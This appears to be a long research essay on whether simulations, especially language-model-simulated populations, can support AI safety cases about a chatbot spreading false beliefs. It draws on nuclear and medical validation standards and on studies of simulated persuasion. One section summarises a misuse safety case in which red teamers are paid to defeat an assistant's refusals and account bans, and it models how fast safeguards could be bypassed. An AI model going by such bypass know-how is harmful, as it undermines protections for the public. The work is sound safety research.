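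*Why computer simulations are not inferences, and in what sense they are experiments*, a reply to Beisbart and Norton, classes simulations as surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly carry out on a different kind of thing from the one they want to learn about. That description fits this case well. On this view, the developer has evidence that this language model, playing these people, spreads the belief at R = 0.7. To say anything about the country, the developer also needs a substitution step, which relies on the claim that the language model passes beliefs on as the country's people would. Someone who regards the simulation as an argument would count that claim among its premises, so the developer has to support it on either view.

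### The spread estimate as an inference step

The most defensible diagram therefore shows the spread estimate as a calculation. The claim of fewer than 600,000 extra believers is at the top, the simulation connects it to five sub-claims, and the evidence for those is beneath them. In the running example, suppose the 100,000 directly persuaded adults are 5% of the 2 million who discuss the topic with the chatbot.

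| Sub-claim | In the running example | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | At most 5% of adults who discuss the topic with the chatbot adopt the belief because of it | Experiments with people |
| Reach | At most 2 million adults discuss the topic with it | Usage figures from earlier releases |
| Onward transmission | Each persuaded adult persuades at most 0.7 others on average | Follow-up studies of participants and their friends |
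| Model structure | The network and the rules do not make the total too low | Comparison with the spread of past beliefs |
| Coverage of scenarios | The runs include every plausible condition that would raise the total above the limit | Expert review and a search for counterexamples |

If all five sub-claims are true, so is the claim at the top. Bloomfield and Rushby want every inference step in a finished safety case to have this property, because any remaining doubt must then be about one of the stated sub-claims. They suggest that a developer who cannot yet close a gap add a side-claim marking what is missing, and leave it without evidence as a reminder. Coverage of scenarios would probably start as such a side-claim, since nobody can easily list all the ways a country might use a chatbot.

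Better measurements can improve the sub-claims about direct effect, reach and onward transmission, but they cannot correct a model's structure. Suppose people adopt the belief more readily once several friends hold it, so that R is 0.7 for the first two rounds of onward persuasion and 0.9 afterwards. The initial 100,000 adults persuade 70,000 others, who persuade another 49,000, and later rounds add about 441,000, bringing the total to about 660,000. A careful study of the early rounds would correctly measure R as 0.7, but the developer's claim would still be false because the model treated R as constant.

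In a simulated population, R is an output, so the developer cannot measure it in a study and use it as an input. The sub-claim about onward transmission is then that real people pass the belief on no more readily than the simulated people do. A developer who did measure R among real people would have much better support for the sub-claim, but would also have less need for the simulation, because with a simple enough model they could calculate the total from R using basic arithmetic.

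Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers build and validate such models separately from the safety case, so that others can review and reuse them. The developer would then document the simulator, including the populations and questions on which it has been tested, and the safety case would cite that document for the sub-claim about structure. All five sub-claims will be somewhat uncertain, and their uncertainties combine.

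### The closest precedent

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantitative model in a similar role. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards, such as training the assistant to refuse harmful requests and banning accounts, keep the expected harm below a threshold.

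The developer starts with a measurement. A red team, whose members get paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. An "uplift model" then converts the times into a yearly risk. It estimates the risk in a world without the assistant, the risk with an unprotected assistant and the risk with a protected one. The uplift is the difference between the risk with the protected assistant and the risk without any assistant. Each risk has the form

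yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The integral is the average probability of success across all attempts.

Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing the novice down. Suppose a novice needs answers to 50 requests and can use five answers a day. This takes ten days with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards for all 50 requests takes another 30 days, the novice reaches the same probability of success only after 40 days, and a novice who gives up sooner never reaches it.

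The developer measures only one of the model's seven inputs, the time needed to get past the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time that novices will spend and their chance of success without the assistant. They also use tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities to estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant and the number of requests a novice would make per day.

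The model also rests on six assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, but maintain that the developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

In the written safety case, the developer claims that the uplift model conservatively estimates the risk, given the red team's results. Two further claims support this, one that the assumptions are conservative and one that the experts' parameter values are. The evidence for both is expert assessment, so the case for trusting the model's result rests on expert judgement. The result itself does not appear as evidence.

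Clymer and colleagues also use the same model to simulate what would happen if someone found a way to defeat all the safeguards at once. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. This conclusion supports the safety case directly, and experts again have to show that the simulation's assumptions are conservative.

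Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but advise caution when a safety case is highly sensitive to the model's details. They also warn that very conservative estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

A developer could copy this arrangement for persuasion, but a spread model would be harder to defend because it is likely to be highly sensitive to its details. In the uplift model, attempts are independent, so a 10% error in the number of attempts produces a 10% error in the risk. In a spread model, people influence one another, so a 10% increase in R, from 0.8 to 0.88, raises the total by 67%.

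Conservative choices also work less well for a spread model. Experts can set the number of attempts generously high and still get a usable result, but a high value for R quickly pushes the total over the limit. For other parts of the model, it may not be obvious which choice is conservative. A network of close-knit groups slows a belief down if one conversation is enough to pass it on, because people keep meeting friends who already believe it. The same network may speed the belief up if people need to hear it from several friends first.

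The most important difference is that the red team measures the quantity the safeguards are meant to change. For persuasion, developers can measure the direct effect in a comparable way, but the main uncertainty is onward transmission, for which the only inputs so far are judgement and the behaviour of artificial people. Experts could assess whether R = 0.7 is conservative, as they do for the uplift model's parameters, but it is not clear what they would base the assessment on.

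### Uses that do not need the right number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes simulations used for prediction from those used for heuristic purposes, such as exploring possibilities or communicating an idea. It also distinguishes precise predictions from qualitative ones, such as whether a planet's orbit is stable. A developer preparing a safety case may find a simulation useful for exploration even if the total it produces is unreliable.

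Simulation is probably most useful for finding defeaters. Suppose the developer has lowered R to 0.26 because people pass arguments on at human speed, but in some simulated runs, artificial people forward screenshots of the chatbot's answers instead of retelling them. Their friends then read the chatbot's own words in full, and the reason for the lower R no longer applies. The developer can see this problem without trusting the simulated R, then count how often real users share the chatbot's answers, and either answer the defeater or change the safety case.

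Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making the search systematic, partly by writing a countercase, which argues that the top-level claim is false. For persuasion, one team could try to make the simulated total exceed 600,000 using only settings that the developer's experts consider plausible. Each success would be a defeater that the developer has to answer. Finding none would count for much less, because the simulation may leave out an important mechanism.

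A simulation can also show which human studies would be most useful. Suppose the developer knows that the number of directly persuaded adults is within 10% of 100,000, but can only say that R is between 0.3 and 0.9. If R is held at 0.7, the total ranges from 300,000 to about 367,000, whereas if direct persuasion is held at 100,000, the total ranges from about 143,000 to 1,000,000. The next study should therefore measure onward transmission. This recommendation would hold even if the simulation had large errors, because onward transmission would be the larger source of uncertainty in almost any model in which beliefs spread.

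Simulations can also show that the safety margin needs to be wider, but they cannot justify narrowing it on their own. Suppose the developer repeats the simulation with five different language models and gets values of R from 0.5 to 0.9, and therefore totals from 200,000 to 1,000,000. The margin must cover at least that range. If all five values had been close to 0.7, their agreement alone would not justify a narrow margin, because the models may share the same mistakes about people. The developer would also need to show that agreement between language models indicates accuracy, which is a new claim about the simulation.

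The remaining use of simulation is to choose warning signs. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unable to foresee new kinds of attack. To address these, the developer relies on evidence that it will monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case when it finds one and respond effectively. To take a similar approach to persuasion, a developer would need to know what to monitor, and a simulation can suggest what would change early.

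Beliefs among people who never use the chatbot are good evidence about R. After three rounds of onward persuasion, about 153,000 people would have acquired the belief second-hand if R were 0.7, and about 244,000 if it were 0.9, which is 1.5% and 2.4% of a country of 10 million. Surveys of 10,000 people, one before release and one after the third round, could probably distinguish these two values of R, provided that nothing else, such as a news story, had spread the belief in the meantime.

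The total would still be under the limit at that point. With R = 0.9, it would pass 600,000 in the eighth round. If each round took a month, the developer would seem to have about five months to react. But a safety case that relied on those five months would depend on the simulation's timing being right, just as the argument of Clymer and colleagues depends on its three months being right. The developer would also have fewer ways to react. A company can cut off a novice's access to an assistant, but withdrawing the chatbot would not stop the people it had already persuaded from persuading others. In this example, the total would reach 1,000,000 even if the developer withdrew the chatbot as soon as it had persuaded the first 100,000.

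### When "context" hides a claim

Because these uses are legitimate, a developer might describe the whole simulation as context and say that it informs the argument without supporting it. That description is sometimes accurate, but it can also hide a claim that depends on the simulation. This is easy to miss because GSN does not allow evidence beneath an item of context, so a reviewer who follows a claim down to its evidence will never reach a reason to believe the simulation. Context also applies to the entire argument below the claim it is attached to. The guidance in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard lists misuse of context as a common structural error.

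A reviewer can test whether an item is context by asking whether changing it would change what the claim means. Changing the survey sentence that defines the belief would make the developer's claim about a different belief, so that sentence is context. If the simulation had given R = 0.9 instead of 0.7, the claim of fewer than 600,000 extra believers would mean the same thing but be much harder to believe. The value of R therefore supports the claim, even if the developer's diagram marks it as context.

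Some wordings pass this test but make the claim nearly worthless. For example, a developer could limit the scope to "a population in which each persuaded person persuades 0.7 others". R is then part of the claim's meaning, and the claim follows almost by arithmetic. But the claim now describes a hypothetical country, and someone must argue that the real country is like it before the model is released there. That argument needs the same sub-claim about onward transmission that the developer's wording hid.

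A claim can depend on a simulation that doesn't appear in the diagram. Suppose that in the simulated runs, people over 60 hardly ever pass the belief on. The developer therefore recruits only younger adults for a study of onward transmission, finds that R is 0.5, and cites the study as evidence about the whole country. All the evidence in the diagram comes from real people, but generalizing from younger adults to the whole country relies on the language model having simulated people over 60 accurately. The developer should either state this assumption as a claim and give evidence for it, or recruit people over 60 as well.

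## What assurance standards require of evidence produced by models

Safety engineers often rely on a model because they cannot run the test. In a nuclear safety case, for example, they have to predict where the fuel would go if the reactor's core melted. Regulators in several industries accept such predictions under certain conditions, which are a good guide to what a developer would have to do before a reviewer could rely on a simulated R of 0.7.

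### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases. The current edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), includes eight on the validity of data and models. ONR substantially rewrote its inspectors' guide to applying them, *Assurance of validity of data and models*, in April 2026. ONR is also revising the principles. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), condenses the eight into five but keeps most of the substance. According to ONR's *safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), comments were due by 18 September, and the final version should appear in December.

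Under these principles, operators can use calculations as evidence of how a nuclear plant would behave in an accident, including the strength of its structures and the radiation people would receive. ONR assesses each use of a calculation method separately rather than approving the method in general, so an operator has to justify a computer code again for each new safety case. Inspectors do take the code's history into account and concentrate on what is new.

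The guide distinguishes verification, which checks that a program correctly carries out the model its authors intended, from validation, which checks that the model suits the facility and the processes inside it. In a spread simulation, verification would catch a coding error that gave everyone twice as many friends, while validation would catch artificial people who were twice as talkative as real ones, even if the program ran correctly. Inspectors concentrate on validation because it is harder and takes more work.

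Wherever possible, the operator should compare the model with operating experience, experiments or other real-world data. A common approach is to rank the physical processes that matter most in the accident, then list the test data available for each, from tests that isolate one process to tests of the whole system. ONR would like operators to validate the model as a whole, but accepts that they often have to do it module by module. Even when the model agrees well with data for the whole system, the operator still has to check the important parts, because errors in two parts can cancel out.

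Tests should cover the full range of conditions in the safety case. If the operator extrapolates beyond the tested conditions, it has to justify doing so, and inspectors consider whether it should run more tests.

If comparing a model with the real world is not feasible, the regulator may accept a comparison with another model. The second model's developers must have worked independently, and the model must differ enough in numerical methods or physics to make the comparison worthwhile. Agreement between two closely related models is weak evidence that either is right, although comparing them can help reveal coding errors.

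In its guide, ONR also warns inspectors about human bias. An operator can tune a model until it fits the experiments, leave out awkward data, or repeat an analysis until the result is favourable. ONR allows operators to tune models and exclude data if they document a good reason. It favours blind tests, in which analysts predict the results before seeing them, but notes that such tests are rare.

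Several rules make it difficult for an operator to rest a claim on a model alone, though no rule forbids it. If the predictions are sensitive to the modelling assumptions, ONR expects additional analysis by independent methods. If the uncertainty is large or poorly understood, inspectors should give the analysis less weight, and they should refuse to be drawn into arguments about refining a calculation so that it just meets a target. Suppose a developer's simulation first gives R = 0.84 and a total of 625,000, and the developer then adjusts the friendship network and gets R = 0.83 and a total of 588,000. The adjustment makes the claim of fewer than 600,000 appear true without making the country any safer. In such cases, inspectors take a pessimistic view of the estimate.

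### Accidents with little test data

The closest nuclear equivalent to the spread of a harmful belief is a severe accident, because nobody can reproduce either at full scale. ONR accepts that the experimental data on severe accidents are very uncertain and that the necessary experiments are too large and unusual for one operator. Operators therefore rely on established computer codes developed and tested by international programmes. Inspectors take this into account, but they also examine how the operator deals with the remaining uncertainty, for instance by making deliberately pessimistic ("bounding") assumptions or searching for "cliff edges", where a small change in conditions makes the consequences jump.

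Persuasion does not seem to have any shared codes of this kind. The European Commission's Code of Practice recognises the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and a spread simulator would be a good candidate. Each developer could test it on its own chatbot, and independent researchers could compare it with past beliefs without repeating the work for every company.

Under ONR's principles, severe accident analysis should help nuclear operators find further safety measures and prepare for emergencies. The analysis generally starts with the accident already under way, and operators should not exclude an accident just because it is improbable. At some older plants, it has led to better emergency power supplies for long grid failures.

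A developer could do the same with a simulated society by assuming that a million people already hold the false belief and simulating which groups a correction should reach first. An error in R would matter less here than for the claim of fewer than 600,000, but a badly wrong friendship network could still lead the developer to send the correction to the wrong people.

ONR also wants operators to do research to confirm their modelling assumptions if uncertainty about severe accidents significantly affects the assessed risk. In the running example, that research would again be a study of onward transmission.

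### Influence and consequence

The amount of validation a model needs depends on its use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard V&V 40 and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) apply this principle to medical devices. The manufacturer first defines the context of use, which is the question and decision for which it will rely on the model. The required rigour rises with the model's influence on the decision and with the severity of the consequences if the decision is wrong. A simulation of an implant's strength has less influence if the manufacturer also tests the implant in a laboratory than if the simulation replaces those tests.

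Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, reason similarly about nuclear safety. The requirements for a simulation can be modest if the reactor can withstand much more than the predicted load, because the decision then hardly depends on the simulation. They should be strict if the load is likely to exceed what the reactor can withstand and an error in the simulation could change the decision.

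In the running example, the consequence of wrongly accepting the claim is always that a harmful belief reaches at least 600,000 people. The simulation's influence varies considerably with what else the developer knows.

| Use of the simulation | Influence on the decision | What the developer would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Only support for R = 0.7 | High, because the claim is false if R is above about 0.83 and nothing else would reveal this | A close match with the measured spread of comparable beliefs, and a check with an independent model |
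| Support for a study of real people that found R = 0.6 | Moderate, because the study carries most of the argument | Agreement with the study, and an explanation of any differences |
| A check when only 10,000 adults are directly persuaded | Low, because the claim holds unless R is above about 0.98 | Good reason to think that R is not close to 1 |
| A search for scenarios that experts will then investigate | Very low, because a poor scenario only wastes time | Enough realism to produce plausible scenarios |

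A developer that cannot validate its simulation can therefore reduce the simulation's influence. It could release the chatbot to fewer people at first, or measure onward transmission in a study. Either might be easier than proving that a simulation of 10 million people is accurate.

Somebody still has to judge how much influence a simulation has and whether the evidence is good enough. Lin and Dinh criticise two frameworks from American nuclear regulation, introduced in 1989 and 2005, because analysts using them leave many such judgements unstated. They propose describing a simulation's adequacy in three parts: the scenario, the simulation's ability to predict it, and the degree of belief in that ability.

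The last part matters because a model can match the data by luck. In their example, a program for solid materials sometimes predicts a fluid's behaviour accurately at certain points. Its overall credibility should still be low, since it leaves out the physics of fluids. Likewise, an epidemic model might happen to reproduce the spread of one rumour even though the people who heard it did not behave like people catching a disease.

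### Automated driving and models made of parts

Manufacturers of driverless vehicles also want simulations to stand in for physical tests, because a simulated car can meet far more traffic situations than a real one. EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of these vehicles and includes a credibility assessment for the virtual tools used to validate them. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) summarise the assessment in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* as covering the team's experience, the proof it provides and the traceability of its documentation. They consider the regulation a useful baseline, but too general and qualitative to guarantee scientific rigour.

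They compare it with four other frameworks for judging models, including NASA's standard, and find the same two weaknesses in all of them. One is that the frameworks depend largely on what modellers report about their own work, with few ways for anyone else to check it. The same problem would arise if an AI developer simulated the effects of its own product, and the developer would also have a commercial interest in the result.

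The other weakness is that the frameworks assess one model at a time, whereas engineers usually connect several. Each model may be credible by itself, but small errors can accumulate until the combined result is useless. A spread simulation also combines several parts, such as the chatbot's conversations, the friendship network and the rules for retelling and forgetting. Suppose each believer tells an average of 3.5 people and one in five of them comes to agree, so R is 0.7. If the number told and the share who agree should both be 10% higher, R is about 0.85 and the total is about 654,000, so two errors that look minor separately are together enough to make the developer's claim false.

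ONR's draft principles address part of this problem by adding a requirement that an operator who splits a complex problem among several models should validate each one for its specific role. Barbedienne and colleagues would consider this necessary but insufficient, because the developer would also have to compare the whole simulation's output with real events. They note that reference data for a complete assembly are often unavailable.

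### Evaluation or risk modelling under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code has different requirements for model evaluations and risk modelling, and a simulated society could fall under either. Measure 3.2 mentions simulations and describes evaluations as assessments of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, which builds on the developer's scenarios of harm.

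A full evaluation has to meet the quality requirements in Appendix 3 of the Code, including internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a simulated population, internal validity would mean that the chatbot, rather than chance or the wording of a prompt, caused the difference between the runs with and without it. External validity would mean that the result also holds for real people. A result would be reproducible if another team could obtain it from the same materials. Measure 3.3 asks for "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and does not refer to any of these requirements.

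The classification also affects how much the AI Office sees. The developer has to describe the results of risk modelling. For evaluations, it has to report all results relevant to understanding the risk, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the AI Office asks. Samples from a simulated population could show that the artificial people repeat the chatbot's argument word for word, a problem that would not be visible in a summary giving R = 0.7.

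A sensible way to classify a simulation is by whether the developer's AI model takes part. An agent-based model in which each contact has a 2% chance of spreading a belief does not evaluate an AI model, so it is risk modelling. If the developer's AI model writes messages to the simulated people, the simulation is an evaluation, because it assesses that AI model's propensities and perhaps its effects. In both cases, extrapolating from the simulated people to 10 million real ones is risk modelling.

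The developer should therefore apply the evaluation requirements to the whole simulation. Otherwise, it could avoid the stricter requirements by replacing the chatbot with a fixed probability, which would make the simulation less informative. The Code provides some protection against this by requiring developers to report any information relevant to understanding their risk analysis. The AI Office could argue that this includes the details of any simulation the analysis depends on.

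During development, signatories run lighter-touch evaluations at set points, such as after a certain amount of training, and these do not have to meet Appendix 3. A quick simulation at one of these points could prompt a full assessment by showing that a new version of the chatbot persuades simulated people much more effectively than the last one. The Code also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which suits simulations that search for defeaters.

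The Code stresses the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data. This suggests that a developer could not defend a poorly validated estimate by pointing out that nobody has better data.

### The conditions applied to the running example

The developer first has to define the context of use. Here, it wants to predict how many more adults in one country will adopt a particular false belief because of the chatbot, and to use the answer in a decision about release. Accurately predicting how people will answer an opinion poll next week would not validate a simulator for this use, because the poll does not involve people persuading each other over several months.

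The developer then ranks the processes that determine the total and lists the available data, as a nuclear operator would.

| Process | Available human data | Difference from the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by the chatbot | Conversation experiments on topics such as policy and finance | Participants were paid, and the stakes were low |
| Raising the subject with friends | None found for beliefs that an AI system has instilled | No basis for comparison |
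| Persuading a friend | Experiments in which people argued with strangers | Friends may be more persuasive, but nobody pays them to try |
| Forgetting | Surveys five to ten months after a conversation | Friends may keep reminding each other |
| Reinforcement by several friends | A field experiment with coupons for mobile data | Using a coupon is different from adopting a belief |

Raising the subject and persuading a friend should rank near the top, because together they largely determine R. They are also the processes with the least relevant data. A reviewer could see this from the table without understanding how the simulator works, which is a good reason to include such a table in the safety case.

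Next, the developer must establish the range in which the simulation is valid. Suppose it has tested the simulator against the spread of ten past beliefs, none of which reached more than 200,000 people. The estimate of 333,000 is then an extrapolation, and the limit of 600,000 is even further outside the tested range. Large numbers of believers could change how the belief spreads, for example by attracting news coverage that promotes or discredits it.

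Individual parts of the simulation can also receive inputs outside the range for which they were validated. The rule for reinforcement, for example, might come from a study of people with up to three friends who held a belief, whereas late in the simulation many people have ten such friends. Barbedienne and colleagues point out that conclusions about a combined model are meaningful only if the inputs to each part stay within its validated range. The developer could have the program record every time an input falls outside that range.

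To check the simulation independently, the developer might rerun it with another company's language model simulating the people. This would be a weak check under ONR's guidance, because the two models may have been trained on much of the same text. An agent-based model with rules based on surveys would differ more from the original simulation. But if both simulations used the same friendship network, their agreement would not show that the network was accurate.

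Sensitivity studies need particular care because the total rises faster as R increases. At R = 0.7, an extra 0.01 adds about 11,000 people. If the developer extrapolated from that figure, it would conclude that R could rise to about 0.94 before the claim failed, when the true limit is about 0.83. Barbedienne and colleagues identify this weakness in local sensitivity analysis, which examines small changes around one point and assumes that the model is roughly linear there.

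Changing one input at a time can also mislead. Raising the number of directly persuaded adults from 100,000 to 120,000 brings the total to 400,000, and raising R from 0.7 to 0.8 brings it to 500,000. The claim holds after either change alone, but both together bring the total to 600,000, which makes the claim false. Barbedienne and colleagues describe one solution, the Morris method, which starts from many random combinations of inputs and changes each input in turn from every starting point. For eight inputs and 50 starting points, this takes 50 × (8 + 1) = 450 runs. That is easy for an agent-based model but could take a lot of computation for a simulated population, especially since the developer would have to repeat each run to average out chance.

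The developer also needs to keep the simulation stable enough to check. ONR expects version control, records of testing and independent verification of the inputs. An operator remains responsible for how it uses another company's code. If the developer accesses the language model over the internet, the supplier may update the model before a reviewer tries to repeat the run. The developer should therefore use a version that it can preserve, and record the prompts and settings. ONR's draft would also require the owner of a safety case to tell readers if artificial intelligence had substantially influenced the analysis, which would include the use of a simulated population.

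Preventing bias would be difficult. The developer might try 20 ways of describing the artificial people and get values of R from 0.5 to 0.9. If it reported only the description that gave 0.7, reviewers would not know how much the result depended on that choice. The developer should choose the description using one set of past beliefs, test it on another, and report the failures. But the language model may have read about those beliefs during training, so a blind test would need events it could not have read about.

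The final condition is to keep checking after release. ONR recognises that some data do not exist while a plant is still being designed, and expects the operator to confirm its assumptions through commissioning tests and later operation. For a chatbot, a staged release could serve as the commissioning test. The Code lists gradual expansion of access, with each step depending on monitoring, as a possible safety measure.

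Suppose the developer first releases the chatbot in a region with 500,000 inhabitants, where it directly persuades 5,000 adults. Surveys of the region could distinguish R = 0.7 from R = 0.9 as well as national surveys of the same size, because at any given R, the percentage of second-hand believers would be the same in the region as in the country. But even if R were 0.9, the chatbot would eventually persuade about 50,000 people, directly or second-hand, instead of a million. The test would work only if most of the spread stayed within the region, and it would still cause some harm, so the developer would need good reason to expect that harm to be small.

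### Do these conditions apply to people?

A critic could object that the standards suit machines but not societies. ONR's draft still requires calculation methods to represent "the physical and chemical processes taking place". Water boils according to the same laws in a laboratory as in a reactor, so engineers can repeat an experiment and calculate how its results change with scale. Even then, Lin and Dinh would have little confidence in using a test of one process in a centimetre-sized facility as evidence about a kilometre-sized event. Developers have no known equation for scaling results from a network of 42 accounts to a country of 10 million people. Unlike water, people also respond to events. If newspapers reported that the chatbot was spreading a falsehood, its users might become more sceptical, and an earlier measurement of R would no longer apply.

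The objection is mostly right about the methods. Developers cannot reuse the scaling calculations, and no social experiment is as repeatable as a pump test. But the reasoning that determines how much evidence a model needs does not depend on physics. Whether a simulation is about water or people, a reviewer can consider how much a decision relies on it, how serious an error would be, and how closely the tests resemble the real case. Repeatability is also a matter of degree. No belief spreads in exactly the same way twice, but a developer can still build a track record for a simulator by testing it against the spread of many past beliefs.

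Accepting this reply does not make the developer's task easier. In the running example, the simulation would strongly influence a decision with severe consequences, and there are few relevant data to validate it. By the same reasoning, the developer would have to collect better data or make the decision depend less on the simulation. AI researchers justify using safety cases by their success in industries such as nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if developers leave out the techniques those industries use. By the same argument, a developer cannot cite nuclear simulations as a precedent if it has not validated its own.

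## How closely simulated populations match real ones

A developer who gets R = 0.7 from a simulated population is using language models as substitutes for people. The simulated people may answer differently from the individuals they represent, they may vary less than real people do, and the population may end up with a different number of believers. Most published evidence is about individual answers, but a spread estimate is about the number of believers.

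### Individual answers

The most encouraging results come from surveys and experiments. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of thousands of real survey respondents. The model's answers showed the same relationships between demographics, attitudes and voting as the real respondents' answers, including within subgroups. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced the main findings of psychology and management experiments, though with larger effects than in people. Park and colleagues (2024) simulated people they had interviewed, and *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites this work as an example of language models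 replicating individuals' choices in behavioural dilemmas.

These results could save a developer a lot of work. If a language model can usually predict which of 20 messages people will find persuasive, the developer can test only the most promising ones on people. But R depends on how people's opinions change when they hear an argument, and a survey answer only records an opinion at one moment. Two recent studies tested how well models predict these changes and found worse results.

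In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had eight language models judge replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, where only one reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind. Each model played the poster and judged each reply separately.

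The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their Cohen's kappa scores were between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some posters may have changed their minds without crediting the reply, so a few of the apparent errors may have been correct judgements.

The models also erred in different directions. Half the replies had changed the poster's mind, but the error rates imply that GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, accepted about a third of all replies, while Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80%. If the true R in the running example is 0.7 and R is proportional to the share of arguments people accept, a population simulated with GLM-4.7 would give an R of about 0.455 and a total of about 183,000. A population simulated with the Gemini model would give an R of about 1.11, at which the formula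 has no finite total.

Despite these differences, the models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so agreement between models is a poor sign of accuracy. The prompt also affected the results. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, every model became harder to persuade.

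In a more controlled test, Pohl and colleagues asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. To simulate each participant, they gave a language model that person's profile and initial opinion, along with the same comments.

Five of the six main models showed no systematic bias in either direction, so their simulated final opinions were about right on average. However, the typical error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale, and some of the errors cancelled out only when the researchers combined all three topics. A developer concerned about one false belief cannot count on errors about other topics to offset errors about that belief.

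The simulated twins also failed to identify which comments their human counterparts found convincing. The correlation between the twins' rankings of the comments and the humans' rankings was close to zero for every model. This is a serious problem for a developer who chose a simulated population because it can respond to the wording of an argument. Simulated opinions might shift about as often as real ones, but in response to different arguments.

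The results were much worse when the models had to infer the participants' initial opinions from their demographics and personality traits. All six models got the initial opinions wrong, and the final opinions they simulated were then wrong too. Adding demographic and personality details to the profiles did not consistently improve the results, even when the models were given the initial opinions. A developer should therefore survey the country's opinions before running the simulation and not treat detailed profiles as evidence of accuracy.

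### Persuading people and persuading models

For the July 2025 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory compared real and simulated people in a test of AI persuasion. They recruited 8,913 people to discuss topics such as nuclear energy and a ban on disposable plastics with an AI system that tried to move each person towards the opposite view. The researchers then repeated the conversations with OpenAI's o4-mini in place of the participants, drawing its initial opinions from theirs.

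The AI systems succeeded with 51% of people and moved them by an average of 2.05 points on a ten-point scale. With o4-mini, they succeeded 76% of the time and moved it by 2.78 points. The size of the difference depended on which system was doing the persuading:

| Persuading model | Success with people | Success with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
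| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The researchers considered the trends similar and suggested that language models could stand in for people if someone corrected for the difference. The table shows that this would be hard because the correction varies between models. Of the nine models tested both ways, GPT-4o ranked eighth at persuading people but second at persuading o4-mini. The correction would have to halve GPT-4o's simulated success rate but leave o4-mini's own rate as a persuader almost unchanged. Applied to a simulated R of 0.7, these two corrections would give totals of about 152,000 and 328,000, and a developer with a new chatbot would not know which was closer to the truth. Either correction might also be wrong for onward transmission, where people rather than chatbots do the persuading.

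The February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* summarises the earlier human results but adds no new ones. Instead, it reports tests of ten newer models on a simulated voter. The models succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time, and the researchers concluded that recent reasoning models are significantly more persuasive than earlier ones. This may be true, but the new results are weak evidence for it, because the earlier tests on a simulated voter ranked models differently from the tests on people. The test also cannot separate the best persuaders, since two of them already scored 98.8%. It does provide good evidence of how easily one AI system can influence another.

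The researchers think language models give in easily because developers train them to please users. To make two small models more resistant to manipulation, the researchers retrained them on 9,566 records of human behaviour, supplemented with reasoning written by GPT-4o. The average change of opinion fell from 3.56 points to 1.34 in one model and from 3.29 to 1.68 in the other. People in the 2025 experiment moved by 2.05 points, so the models appear to have gone from more persuadable than people to less persuadable. A modeller could therefore get a wide range of values for R by changing how the simulated people are trained.

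*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports a similar difference in conversations between people and chatbots that took the opposite side. On a five-point scale, the people's opinions changed by 0.12 points more than a control group's, which was not statistically significant. The chatbots' positions moved by 1.20 points, mostly towards neutral. If simulated people behave like these chatbots, much of the opinion change in a simulation could come from their tendency to accommodate whoever they are talking to.

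### The average persona

A simulated population can match the real population's average and still vary too little. Wu and colleagues describe language models as acting like an "average persona", with responses that leave out much of the variation among real people. They attribute this to training, which teaches models to predict likely text and so to favour common ways of thinking over unusual ones.

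Their example is a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess. Simulated players reproduced the most popular human answers (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Pohl and colleagues similarly found that most of their models produced too many neutral opinions and too few strong ones. Their human participants also disagreed about which comments were convincing, while the simulated participants largely agreed.

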